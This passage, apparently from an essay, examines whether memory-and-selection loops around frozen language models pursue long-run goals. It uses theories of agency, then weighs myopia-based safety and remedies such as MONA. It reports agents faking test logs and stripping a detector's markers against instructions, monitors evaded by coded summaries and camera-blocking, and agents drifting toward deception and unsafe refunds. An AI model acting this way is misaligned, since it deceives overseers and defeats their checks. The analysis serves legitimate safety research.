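A model with a single fixed note, "always cooperate", also scores 0.69 on MEG, although it fails the causal test. MEG measures how well behaviour fits a goal under the present rules, while Kenton and colleagues ask whether the behaviour would change if the rules changed. To use MEG on a deployed loop, someone would have to list the possible actions and estimate the long-run reward of each. MacDermott and colleagues have demonstrated their algorithms only in small-scale experiments.

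They prove that a system's MEG is always zero for a utility function that its decisions cannot affect, and this applies directly to the memory systems. Liao and colleagues assume that which tasks arrive does not depend on what MemQ retrieves, so under that assumption retrieval has zero MEG for the goal of making later tasks easier. If the agent's work does change its later tasks, that MEG can be above zero, even with the same model and update rule.

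## Do theories of agency place the goal in a part or in the whole?

In the payoff game, the system's behaviour fitted a long-run goal equally well wherever one drew the agent's boundary. To say which part has the goal, we need an account of what having a goal means. Philosophers have developed several accounts, mostly with organisms, people and firms in mind, and these imply different answers for the loop.

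### Traits that selection has kept

Natural selection has no purposes, but it produces things that look purposeful, such as wings, because birds with better wings left more offspring. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) described organisms as executing adaptations instead of maximising fitness, because selection works through a trait's past results and can't adjust behaviour to an individual's present situation. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the example of taste. If our taste buds aimed at fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

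Similarly, a text-following model with a selected note carries out "always cooperate" even after cooperation has stopped bringing reward, until the selector supplies a different note. But a system can maximise by executing. A chess program only executes instructions, and by doing so it searches for strong moves. In the same way, a model that follows the note "work out which move will bring the most reward over the coming turns" is both executing an adaptation and planning.

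The philosophers Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan used this kind of history to define function. On their *etiological* account, a thing's function is roughly the effect that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. A retained note's function is therefore to produce the effect that led the selector to keep it. The note about writing tests makes the agent's output longer and raises its later scores. Under twenty-turn scoring, the selector kept the note because it raised later scores, so raising them is its function. The note keeps this function in a project that resets after every task, even though it fails to raise later scores there, much as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping.

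The account distinguishes loops that behave identically. Three of the selectors described earlier would all keep "always cooperate", for different reasons.

| Selector | Why the note stays | The note's function |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up ten turns | Cooperation raises later rewards in the run | To raise later rewards |
| Counts one turn, and each note inherits its own state | Past cooperation left a good state | To leave a good state for the next turn |
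| Counts one turn from a random start, and the lowest score wins | Cooperation costs 1/2 immediately | To lose present reward |

In the second row, the note has a function that concerns the future although the selector counts only the present.

The etiological account thus places the purpose in the archive and its history. This makes function a poor guide to what the system will do. Suppose a programmer types "always cooperate" into a new archive. These words affect the model exactly as the selected note does, but they have no history of selection to give them a function, though the programmer's intention may give them one. A defender of the account can accept this, since it was meant to explain why something is there.

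The further claim that the selector has no purpose is harder to defend, because it relies on an imperfect comparison with evolution. MemRL stores a value for every memory and ranks memories by it, but nothing in nature calculates an organism's fitness. A language model also uses its knowledge of the task when it writes a new note, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they would help. Even in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, where bankruptcy removed prompts, a program chose the replacements' parents by profit. One can therefore deny that natural selection has purposes and still hold that a selector with an explicit score has one.

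### Goals as whatever predicts behaviour

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance relies on the assumption that the system will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. Someone using the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs and desires, whatever its history.

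Whether to ascribe a long-run goal to the loop depends on how many turns one tries to predict. If the model follows the text it is given, reading the note is enough to predict a single turn, and ascribing a long-run goal adds nothing. Dennett's example of a lectern is similar. One could correctly predict that the lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but everyone already knew it would stay put.

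Over many runs, assuming a goal does help predict what the loop will do. Suppose an experimenter varies the immediate gain from defecting and lets the ten-turn selector settle each time. With "always cooperate" and "always defect" in the archive, defection wins only when the gain exceeds 0.9, so the loop settles on cooperation at gains of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and on defection at 0.95. Someone who assumes that the loop's goal is the most reward over ten turns predicts all four results without reading the archive. Someone who assumes that its goal is present reward predicts defection every time, which is correct only at 0.95.

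Attributing a long-run goal to the loop still gives poor predictions just after each change, while the selector is collecting new scores. But Dennett doesn't require predictions to be perfect, and he allows two patterns to be present in the same behaviour. On his view, the loop can therefore have a long-run goal even if the model inside it has none.

Even if complete logs let an engineer explain every move by the stored values and notes, she could miss a pattern that goals describe. Dennett makes a similar point with imaginary Martians who can calculate the motion of every particle on Wall Street. They can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But if they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern. Similarly, the engineer could fail to notice that many differently worded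 notes would have led to the same cooperation.

The intentional stance may be too generous, since it also works a little for thermostats and even lightning. Dennett accepts this but thinks the beliefs of simple systems have very little content. A thermostat's mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train just as well, so little about it concerns temperature. Similarly, a selector on its own, such as MemRL's update rule, would raise any number supplied as the reward. Once the system has a capable model and an archive of notes about one firm's customers, it would suit far fewer other uses. On Dennett's account, the selector and score give the system's goal its direction, but much of the goal's specific content comes from the archive and the model.

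### Otto's notebook

In the examples so far, the archive sits outside the model. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that something outside a person's head can be part of that person's mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he always carries. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she remembered it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

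They list four features that make Otto's case clear. They doubt that the last is essential, but think the others play a crucial role.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | An archive with an outside selector |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | He rarely acts without consulting it when it would help | Present if most tasks come with notes |
| Easy access | He can turn to any page | The model gets only what the selector supplies |
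| Automatic endorsement | He trusts what he reads | Varies, since most notes measured in ALFWorld hardly changed the model's choices |
| Past endorsement | An entry is there because he once accepted it | An entry stays because of its score |

The archive is therefore a weaker case than the notebook, mainly because something else controls access to it. Suppose a nurse goes through Otto's notebook every night and removes the addresses of places that harmed his health in the months after he visited. Otto's outings gradually become better for him, although he never thinks about next month. We would naturally ascribe the long-run aim to the nurse. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto believes what someone has inserted by tampering with his notebook, but they don't answer the question.

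However, if the selector is part of the agent, its edits are no more tampering than ordinary forgetting is. The dispute is about whether the selector is part of the agent, so the list cannot determine where the agent ends.

Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, whose notebook wrongly gives the address as 51st Street. He wants the same thing as Otto but goes to the wrong place. A present-maximising model that reads the false note "cooperating scores 1 more this turn" is like Twin Otto. Its goal is present reward, but it has a false belief about how to get it. Even if the note counts as part of the model's mind, it adds a belief but no desire for later reward.

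Adams and Aizawa reject this approach in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They joke that, by its reasoning, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call the mistake the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is inferring that X is part of Y because X interacts closely with Y. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract, for example, are coupled to it but aren't part of it. It would be easy to make the same mistake about the loop, for instance by treating a customer as part of the agent because the customer's replies determine every reward.

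Adams and Aizawa hold that whether a process is cognitive depends on its own nature. They propose that a cognitive process must involve content that, unlike a stop sign, doesn't get its meaning from social convention. The words in a stored note do get their meaning from convention, so on this view the note is a tool. The frozen model may fail the same test, because Adams and Aizawa think, based on the evidence, that cognitive processes occur only in the brain. They concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (Piredda, 2017) defends the extended mind against both the charge that it rests on a fallacy and the demand for such a theory.

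### The man in the Chinese room

A whole may also have a property that none of its parts has. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing he can't read and English rules for matching the symbols. By following the rules, he gives answers that look like a native speaker's. According to the *systems reply*, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the system of man, rules and paper does.

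In the loop, the model corresponds closely to the man in Searle's Chinese room and the archive to his rule book, though a selector keeps rewriting the archive. Someone who applies the systems reply to goals could say that the system pursues long-run reward even if the model doesn't.

Searle replies that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either. In the loop, the result depends on what the man memorises. If he memorises only the current notes, he still doesn't adjust to new payoffs, but if he also memorises the selector's procedure and follows it, he tallies ten-turn totals and switches notes when the totals change. That makes him a non-myopic optimizer in the weak sense. Anyone who carries out the whole procedure is an optimizer in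 this sense, whereas Searle argues that carrying out a procedure isn't enough for understanding.

Searle could still deny that the man wants the later reward, since the man may be updating a tally whose purpose he doesn't know. Searle holds that we describe artefacts as knowing or perceiving things only because our tools are "extensions of our purposes". On that view, a thermostat has no goal of its own, and the aim of a loop belongs to the people who built it. A practical objection is that a selector may keep notes because of effects its designers never thought of, and the designers' purposes can't explain why those notes are there.

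### When a group decides what no member wants

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes a group whose judgment can differ from its members' judgments. Three workers own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable.

| Worker | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
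|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on each reason and then accepts the conclusion those votes imply, it gives up the pay rise, although all three workers oppose this. Pettit argues that groups with a shared purpose will be under strong pressure to decide in a similar way. A political party that votes in March against higher taxes and in June for more defence spending can't hold a free vote in September on other spending without risking inconsistency. Pettit counts a group that makes its judgments consistent over time as an agent in its own right.

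The payoff game has a similar structure, since defection earns a higher reward in any single turn but cooperation earns more over ten. However, the workers' result comes from combining judgments on connected questions, while the game's result comes from each move changing the next turn's reward. The game therefore shows that an action can be best over all ten turns without being best in any single turn, but it doesn't show that the loop forms judgments.

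Christian List, who developed the theory of group agency with Pettit, applies it to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that an intentional agent needs states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. MemRL arguably qualifies, because its stored values represent how well each memory has worked, its ranking rule favours higher reward, and it acts through the model. List also holds that we are provisionally justified in treating a group as an agent if we can't explain its behaviour otherwise. This excludes a random collection of pedestrians, and probably also unconnected companies that happen to copy one another's successful prompts.

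Pettit's requirement of consistency is harder to meet. An archive can hold both "always cooperate" and "always defect" indefinitely, and nothing forces the loop to reject one of them. If the notes are the loop's judgments, those judgments are inconsistent. The loop's stored values come closer to meeting the requirement, because the selector revises them as results arrive.

Pettit also considers the objection that a real agent's behaviour must come from its own organisation, not from "remote control or advance rigging". He thinks this objection doesn't apply to integrated groups, because they form their judgments internally. It applies in part to a loop. Its selector computes its own estimates, but someone else chose the score in advance. The loop usually can't change that score, whereas the three workers can decide to pursue another purpose.

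Critics of group agency point out that members may vote strategically to control a group's decision, so an observer who considers only the group's attitudes can miss the real explanation for it. This objection matters less for a text-following model, which has no goal about which notes survive, but it would matter for a model that had its own aims and wrote notes to influence later turns.

### Where the disagreement matters

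All these accounts are compatible with the same description of the mechanism. They differ over which facts make something a purpose, as three variants of the loop show.

| Variant | Etiological function | Intentional stance | Group agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten-turn loop is running | The kept notes have a long-run function | The system has a long-run goal | The system may be an agent |
| The selector is off, but the selected note remains | The note keeps its function | Reading the note predicts just as well | Nothing revises the system's estimates |
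| The selector is off, and a programmer typed the same note | The note has no function from selection | Reading the note predicts just as well | Nothing revises the system's estimates |

Part of the dispute is about words. One person can call the archive part of the agent's mind and another can call it a tool, yet both can agree on every move the system will make with or without it. Clark and Chalmers recommend a wider use of "belief" because they find it more useful in explanation. Adams and Aizawa think there is a real scientific difference between brains and notebooks, but that difference doesn't change the predicted moves in the payoff game.

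Other disagreements lead to different predictions if one applies an account to the wrong period. When the payoffs change, someone who thinks only of executed adaptations expects the old behaviour to continue, and is right until selection catches up and the behaviour changes, as someone who ascribes a goal to the whole would expect. The choice of account also affects what people do about an unwanted note. If the purpose is in the note, deleting the note removes it. But if the selector still rewards the same effect, a reworded version may soon replace the note, so the designers also have to change the score or the conditions under which the loop earns it.

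The designers' part is clearest when they choose a twenty-turn score, because they make long-run results the standard even if they don't choose the methods. The support agent described earlier is a less clear case. Its designers reward resolved requests because they want to help customers, but the selector keeps a note that asks every customer to write back and confirm. On the etiological account, the note's function is to bring in easy requests. If a tool's purposes are only those of its makers, nothing in the system has that purpose, because nobody intended it. Either way, the designers chose a score that rewards such requests and let the agent influence which requests arrived, so they may be responsible for carelessness, though not for intending the result. How careless they were depends on what they could have foreseen. The score covered only one request, but that is a poor excuse if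 they knew customers would return.

Responsibility can also be divided among several teams. One may supply the model, another the scoring rule, and a third may decide that notes should persist from one customer to the next. Each can truthfully say that its own part didn't aim at the outcome, so their individual shares of responsibility may add up to less than the outcome warrants. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that some organised groups can bear responsibility that doesn't reduce to their members' shares. In this example, the natural group to hold responsible is the company.

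List distinguishes intentional agents from moral ones, so whether the loop could be responsible is a separate question from whether it is an agent. A selector that ranks notes by reward applies a standard but cannot judge whether that standard is right. For high-stakes uses, List would allow autonomous systems only if they function as moral agents or if an agreement transfers liability for what they do. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that the demand for moral machines is too onerous. It also argues that transfer agreements can plausibly fill the gap in responsibility only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. For a company that runs a loop, those grounds would include having chosen the score and being able to change it.

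## Does the safety case for myopic models survive the loop, and what could restore it?

Researchers wanted myopic models because a model that gives no weight to later turns has no reason to set up a scheme whose benefits come later. But a selector can keep a note that contains such a scheme, and a text-following model will carry it out. A forum exchange from 2021 covers much of the dispute over whether this ruins the safety case.

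In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2021) proposed a model whose objective concerns only its own next output, such as matching what a trusted far-sighted process would produce. His example of such a process was HCH, a hypothetical setup where a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can call on further copies. The model would reason about distant consequences whenever the imitation required it, but its objective would not include them, so it would have no incentive to deceive anyone.

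Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected that designing a machine whose effects unfold over hours and days is far-sighted work, whatever parts produce the design. The commenter TekhneMakre restated this as a kind of conservation law, in wording Yudkowsky endorsed: if a system's plans bring about chosen distant results, the system must have reasoned about those results. Another commenter, johnswentworth, guessed that Yudkowsky would next reply that "the non-myopia has been wrapped up somewhere else", for instance in HCH. That part would then be dangerous or, more realistically, not capable enough.

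In reply, Hubinger said he tended to think HCH was not dangerous, though he agreed that it was probably too weak. He thought stronger objectives existed that would also be safe, provided the optimizer pursuing them was myopic. A commenter called dxu, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, answered that this did not solve the problem, because a model that imitates a deceptive process well enough will deceive too. Hubinger called that obviously true, and his solution was to avoid imitating anything deceptive.

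He was proposing a single optimizer, not a loop, but his answer gives a condition that also applies to loops, which is that the far-sighted structure around the model must itself be safe. People had reasons to trust HCH before they proposed imitating it, but a selector keeps whatever text scored well, even if nobody has looked at it. For loops, I think the objectors have the stronger argument on this point.

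TekhneMakre's law is less convincing when applied to a loop. In the payoff game, a ten-turn selector settles on cooperation by using observed results, without anything in the system reasoning about later turns. The law is more plausible for a plan that has to work the first time, as the one in Yudkowsky's example probably would, because a selector then has no results to learn from.

Part of the safety case survives. A per-turn myopic model will not write notes *in order to* steer later turns, which removes one possible source of long-run schemes. The remaining sources are chance variation, text written by people, and requests for a long-run plan.

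### What score-driven loops have done against their designers' intent

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code of its own coding agents, sometimes produced agents that pretended to use a tool. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that wrote a fake log of passing tests, later read the log, and took it as evidence that its changes worked. The developers then asked the system to fix the fault and scored agents on how rarely it appeared. One agent reached a perfect score after two modifications by removing the markers the detector relied on, against explicit instructions, but the fault remained. Another agent reduced the fault without tampering with the markers and scored 1.67 out of 2.

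The developers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, because agents cheated this way more often when they could read it. But removing the markers raised the agent's own score on its current tasks, so a selector that ignored later results would have favoured the change just as strongly.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* describes several loops around frozen models. In one, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on programming tasks for three rounds and summarized its experience as written strategies. The researchers then put those strategies in its context and asked it for harmful code. In another, a search tested 20 versions of a workflow built around Qwen2.5-72B and kept the one that solved the most programming problems. The last column of the table shows the results after the researchers added a short warning to the prompt. They told the coding agent that memories were for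 reference only, and they asked the workflow step that chooses among answers to consider safety.

| | Before | After the loop | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent: attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

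The winning workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers independently and picked the best, which tended to be the most detailed. For a harmful request, the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous. In both loops the score measured only success at programming, so a longer or shorter horizon would have made no obvious difference to safety.

The same researchers wrote 40 test cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the model a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. Across seven models, an average of 71.8% of responses were unsafe with the records, and none were unsafe without them. In one medical case, the model offered reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the result shows how strongly models follow misleading records, but not whether selection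 would produce such records.

They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, this time with a record that came from the loop. This is the run in which safety collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred that refunds bring high ratings. The rating arrived with the request itself, so one-turn scoring is enough to explain the harm. A longer horizon might have prevented it if the score had included the money the company lost.

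Competition can have a similar effect. *Evolving Deception* (2026) covers 50 scenarios and six language-model agents that revised their own strategies while competing for gains such as winning bids. The agents drifted towards deception even where honest strategies remained viable. The researchers attribute this to deceptive strategies carrying over better between tasks. A false claim that wins a bid brings its gain at once, so a selector that counted only the present bid would favour it, but one that also counted what happened after the buyer found out might not.

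None of these harms needed a long scoring horizon, so none is good evidence that a loop undermines myopia. Myopia was never meant to prevent cheating that is rewarded within a single step. The best evidence of a harm that works through later effects is still the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, in which the outer loop copied weights. For frozen models, the argument for long-run danger rests mainly on a well-understood mechanism and much less on observed cases.

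### The remedies on one example

The support agent described earlier shows that most remedies don't separate useful far-sighted notes from useless ones. "Find the cause" resolves 70% of requests against 80% for "fix it fast", but avoids the 30-point drop on the customer's next request. The note that asks customers to write back and confirm helps nobody. If each customer keeps the same note and the selector adds up a month of results, both of these far-sighted notes do well. The table gives the effect I expect from each remedy on its own.

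| Remedy | "Find the cause" | "Write back and confirm" |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the present request | Still wins | Still gains |
| Rotate notes among customers | Loses by 10 points | Gains nothing |
| Keep follow-up requests out of the loop | Loses by 10 points | Gains nothing |
| Erase the archive regularly | Wins again after each erasure | Gains again after each erasure |
| Have people review the notes | Stays | Goes, if the reviewer sees its effect |
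| Score by approval given in advance | Wins, if the reviewer foresees enough of the benefit | Gains nothing, if the selector compares notes on the same requests |

### Capping the horizon and rotating the notes

A cap on the scoring horizon is appealing because a designer can read it off the scoring formula, but it works only if the horizon is counted in small units, such as turns rather than whole tasks. Suppose an agent writes tests and then writes code to pass them. Thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for being correct, and the code then earns 0.5 against the thorough tests and 1 against the trivial ones. A selector that scores the whole task, as MemRL does, gives 1.4 to a note recommending thorough tests and 1.9 to a note recommending trivial ones. A selector that scores only the test-writing turn gives each note 0.9, which removes the pressure towards trivial tests but adds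 none towards thorough ones.

Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step safely smaller than one in which the system could do unacceptable damage. They think this could be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems. They also describe an intermediate setting in which rewards from the next M steps count in full and later rewards don't count at all. A nonzero discount factor never reduces later rewards to zero. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten turns away still counts for about a thousandth of its value.

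MemQ's losses at γ = 0 suggest that the cap lowers performance. The cap also fails completely in the support example, because when a note stays with the same customers, the later effects of its earlier use count as its present reward.

Rotation blocks that route. In the 2020 unit tests it removed most of the far-sighted behaviour, although it had no significant effect in the news simulation. With text, it also conflicts with retrieval, which is meant to send similar requests to the same note. Rotation would also lower the support agent's success rate. Once "fix it fast" takes over, every customer arrives with a harder request and the rate settles at 50%, whereas "find the cause" would have kept it at 70%.

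Rotation can also fail when the selector copies whole archives instead of single notes. Imagine two companies that each rotate notes among their own customers, one with an archive full of "always cooperate" and the other with an archive full of "always defect". In the payoff game, the first company's notes always follow a cooperation and get 0 per turn, while the second company's get −1/2. A selector that copies archives from the more successful company will spread cooperation, even though no single note is ever affected by its own consequences. To prevent this, notes have to rotate between the units that the selector compares, which here are the companies.

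### Isolating tasks and erasing the archive

If nothing the agent does in one task can affect another task that counts toward a note's value, shaping the future can't raise any note's value. Benchmarks meet this condition by resetting the environment between tasks. A company can't reset its customers or discard each day's code, but it could learn the values of its notes in a resettable copy of the environment and keep those values fixed in real use. The notes would then stop adapting to real use, and notes whose benefits appear only in later tasks, including useful ones, would get no credit for those benefits.

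The stricter version also stops text from passing between tasks, which prevents some harms that don't involve scoring. *Your Agent May Misevolve* describes an agent that built a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details from customer data. The agent later used the tool on medical records and left in the age and postal code, which were enough to identify patients. But without stored text, the system has no archive and cannot learn. Isolation is also easy to get wrong, since an agent that works on real files can leave text in a comment or a log, and an agent may read it during a later task.

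Erasing the archive at intervals limits the horizon, because the selector can't credit a note that no longer exists. But selection can still have an effect between erasures. With two notes and little noise, a ten-turn selector can identify the better one in 20 turns. If the selector erases the archive every 100 turns and the model then writes both notes again, the better note will guide the model for most of the remaining 80 turns. Erasing every 20 turns would prevent this, but it would also keep the loop from learning almost anything else.

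Periodic erasure can also come at the wrong time. In the customer-service simulation, erasing the memory every 50 rounds would have missed the refund that caused the collapse, and the bad rule would have stayed until round 100. Erasure must also cover the records the model draws its lessons from, or the same rule can return. Where memories are poor, erasing them may lose little. In the experiments of Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, agents that discarded their guidance after one use did better than agents that stored it.

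### Reading the archive

Anyone can read a system's notes without having to infer intentions from the model's weights, which nobody can do with any confidence. Sakana AI credits the traceable record of every code change with letting the developers catch the agent that removed the markers. This is evidence in favour of review, but it comes from an easy case, because the developers had built the detector and forbidden exactly this change, so they knew what a violation would look like.

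Harmful text is often less conspicuous. A reviewer would probably have approved the workflow that picks the best of three answers. "Customers who receive refunds give higher ratings" may be true, and the request to write back and confirm reads like good service. Because a note's wording doesn't show why it survived, a reviewer also needs to see its scores, preferably with examples of what the model did after reading the note.

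At two minutes each, a person would need about 93 hours to read the 2,785 candidate notes that Yin and colleagues measured from ALFWorld's household tasks. Another model could read them instead, but it may miss the same problems as the first model.

Review also selects for notes that get past the reviewer. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. If a reviewer catches 95% of harmful notes and the loop produces 50 independent rewordings of the same idea, the chance that at least one gets through is 92%. The selector then copies the version that got through, so the system can evade review without any part of it intending to.

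### Approval by foresight

The remaining remedy keeps long-run planning but moves it to someone who can explain it. MONA, whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, scores each action as

$$r^{I} + r^{A}$$

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer gives this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can then learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

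Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments. In both language-model environments, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards. They differed only in whether a reward at the second step could also reinforce the first.

The researchers rewarded Gemini 1.5 Flash first for writing correct test cases for a programming problem, and then for writing code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. It got a high measured reward, but its code did badly on proper held-out tests. The version trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better code. These results come from ten training runs per method, with a model that the researchers had told to program badly so that it had something to learn.

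**Deciding on loans.** The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had made the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey it through the summary's tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. It hardly ever triggered the monitor, and it scored higher than any honest rewriting would allow. Its results fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the application. MONA's results did not change, and its score was about the best possible without using nationality.

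In a small grid world, an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. An agent can block the camera with one box and then score twice. Agents with a long optimization horizon did this, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, it could still perform well without cheating at some horizon.

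The most relevant result for a loop is a failure in the loan environment. The researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial in which a frozen copy of the model completed the task, and they used the result of its decision as the approval for the summary. The smuggling returned because the agent learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen model. A selector that scores notes by what a frozen model goes on to achieve has much the same structure, so calling its score "approval" would not make it safe.

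Approval can also come to depend on outcomes in less obvious ways. An overseer might ask a prediction market how well an action will turn out. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it. The safest but most restrictive approval comes from an overseer who judges whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task, without watching what the agent does next.

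An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that nobody can recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the program AlphaGo played in 2016, which baffled expert Go players but which they later judged to be brilliant. The agent can also still cheat within one step, for instance by writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect, and it still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first.

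The method was built for training a policy, and all three experiments used it that way. To apply it to stored text, a reviewer would give each note an approval score A before the system used the note, and the selector would rank notes by present reward plus A. "Find the cause" would then score 0.7 + A against 0.8 for "fix it fast". It wins if A is above 0.1, so the reviewer has to foresee only a third of the 30-point benefit. That tolerance fits the result with noisy approval. "Write back and confirm" would get no approval from a reviewer who saw no value in it.

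However, the proof behind MONA does not carry over automatically. It concerns an action taken in a given state, whereas a selector compares the average scores of notes that may have been used in quite different states. If a note is always used with the same customers, the easy confirmations still raise its present reward. No approval rule prevents that, so the selector has to compare notes on the same requests.

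Yin and colleagues already do half of this with a frozen model, because they replay the same decision with and without a candidate note. They also store the note word for word, so the agent later reads exactly the text they tested. On ALFWorld, notes that had to shift the model's preferences in the right direction gave a success rate 28.6% higher, in relative terms, than notes that only had to change them. But the agent decides in hindsight which direction was right, so by MONA's standard this approval depends on outcomes.

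One could keep the replay but have a reviewer rate the two actions, one taken with the note and one without. The reviewer would see the saved situation but not how either action turned out. The selector would use only these ratings and the immediate rewards. This would require a replay and a judgement for every candidate note, and it would miss any note that is harmless in the situation where the agent wrote it but harmful in another.
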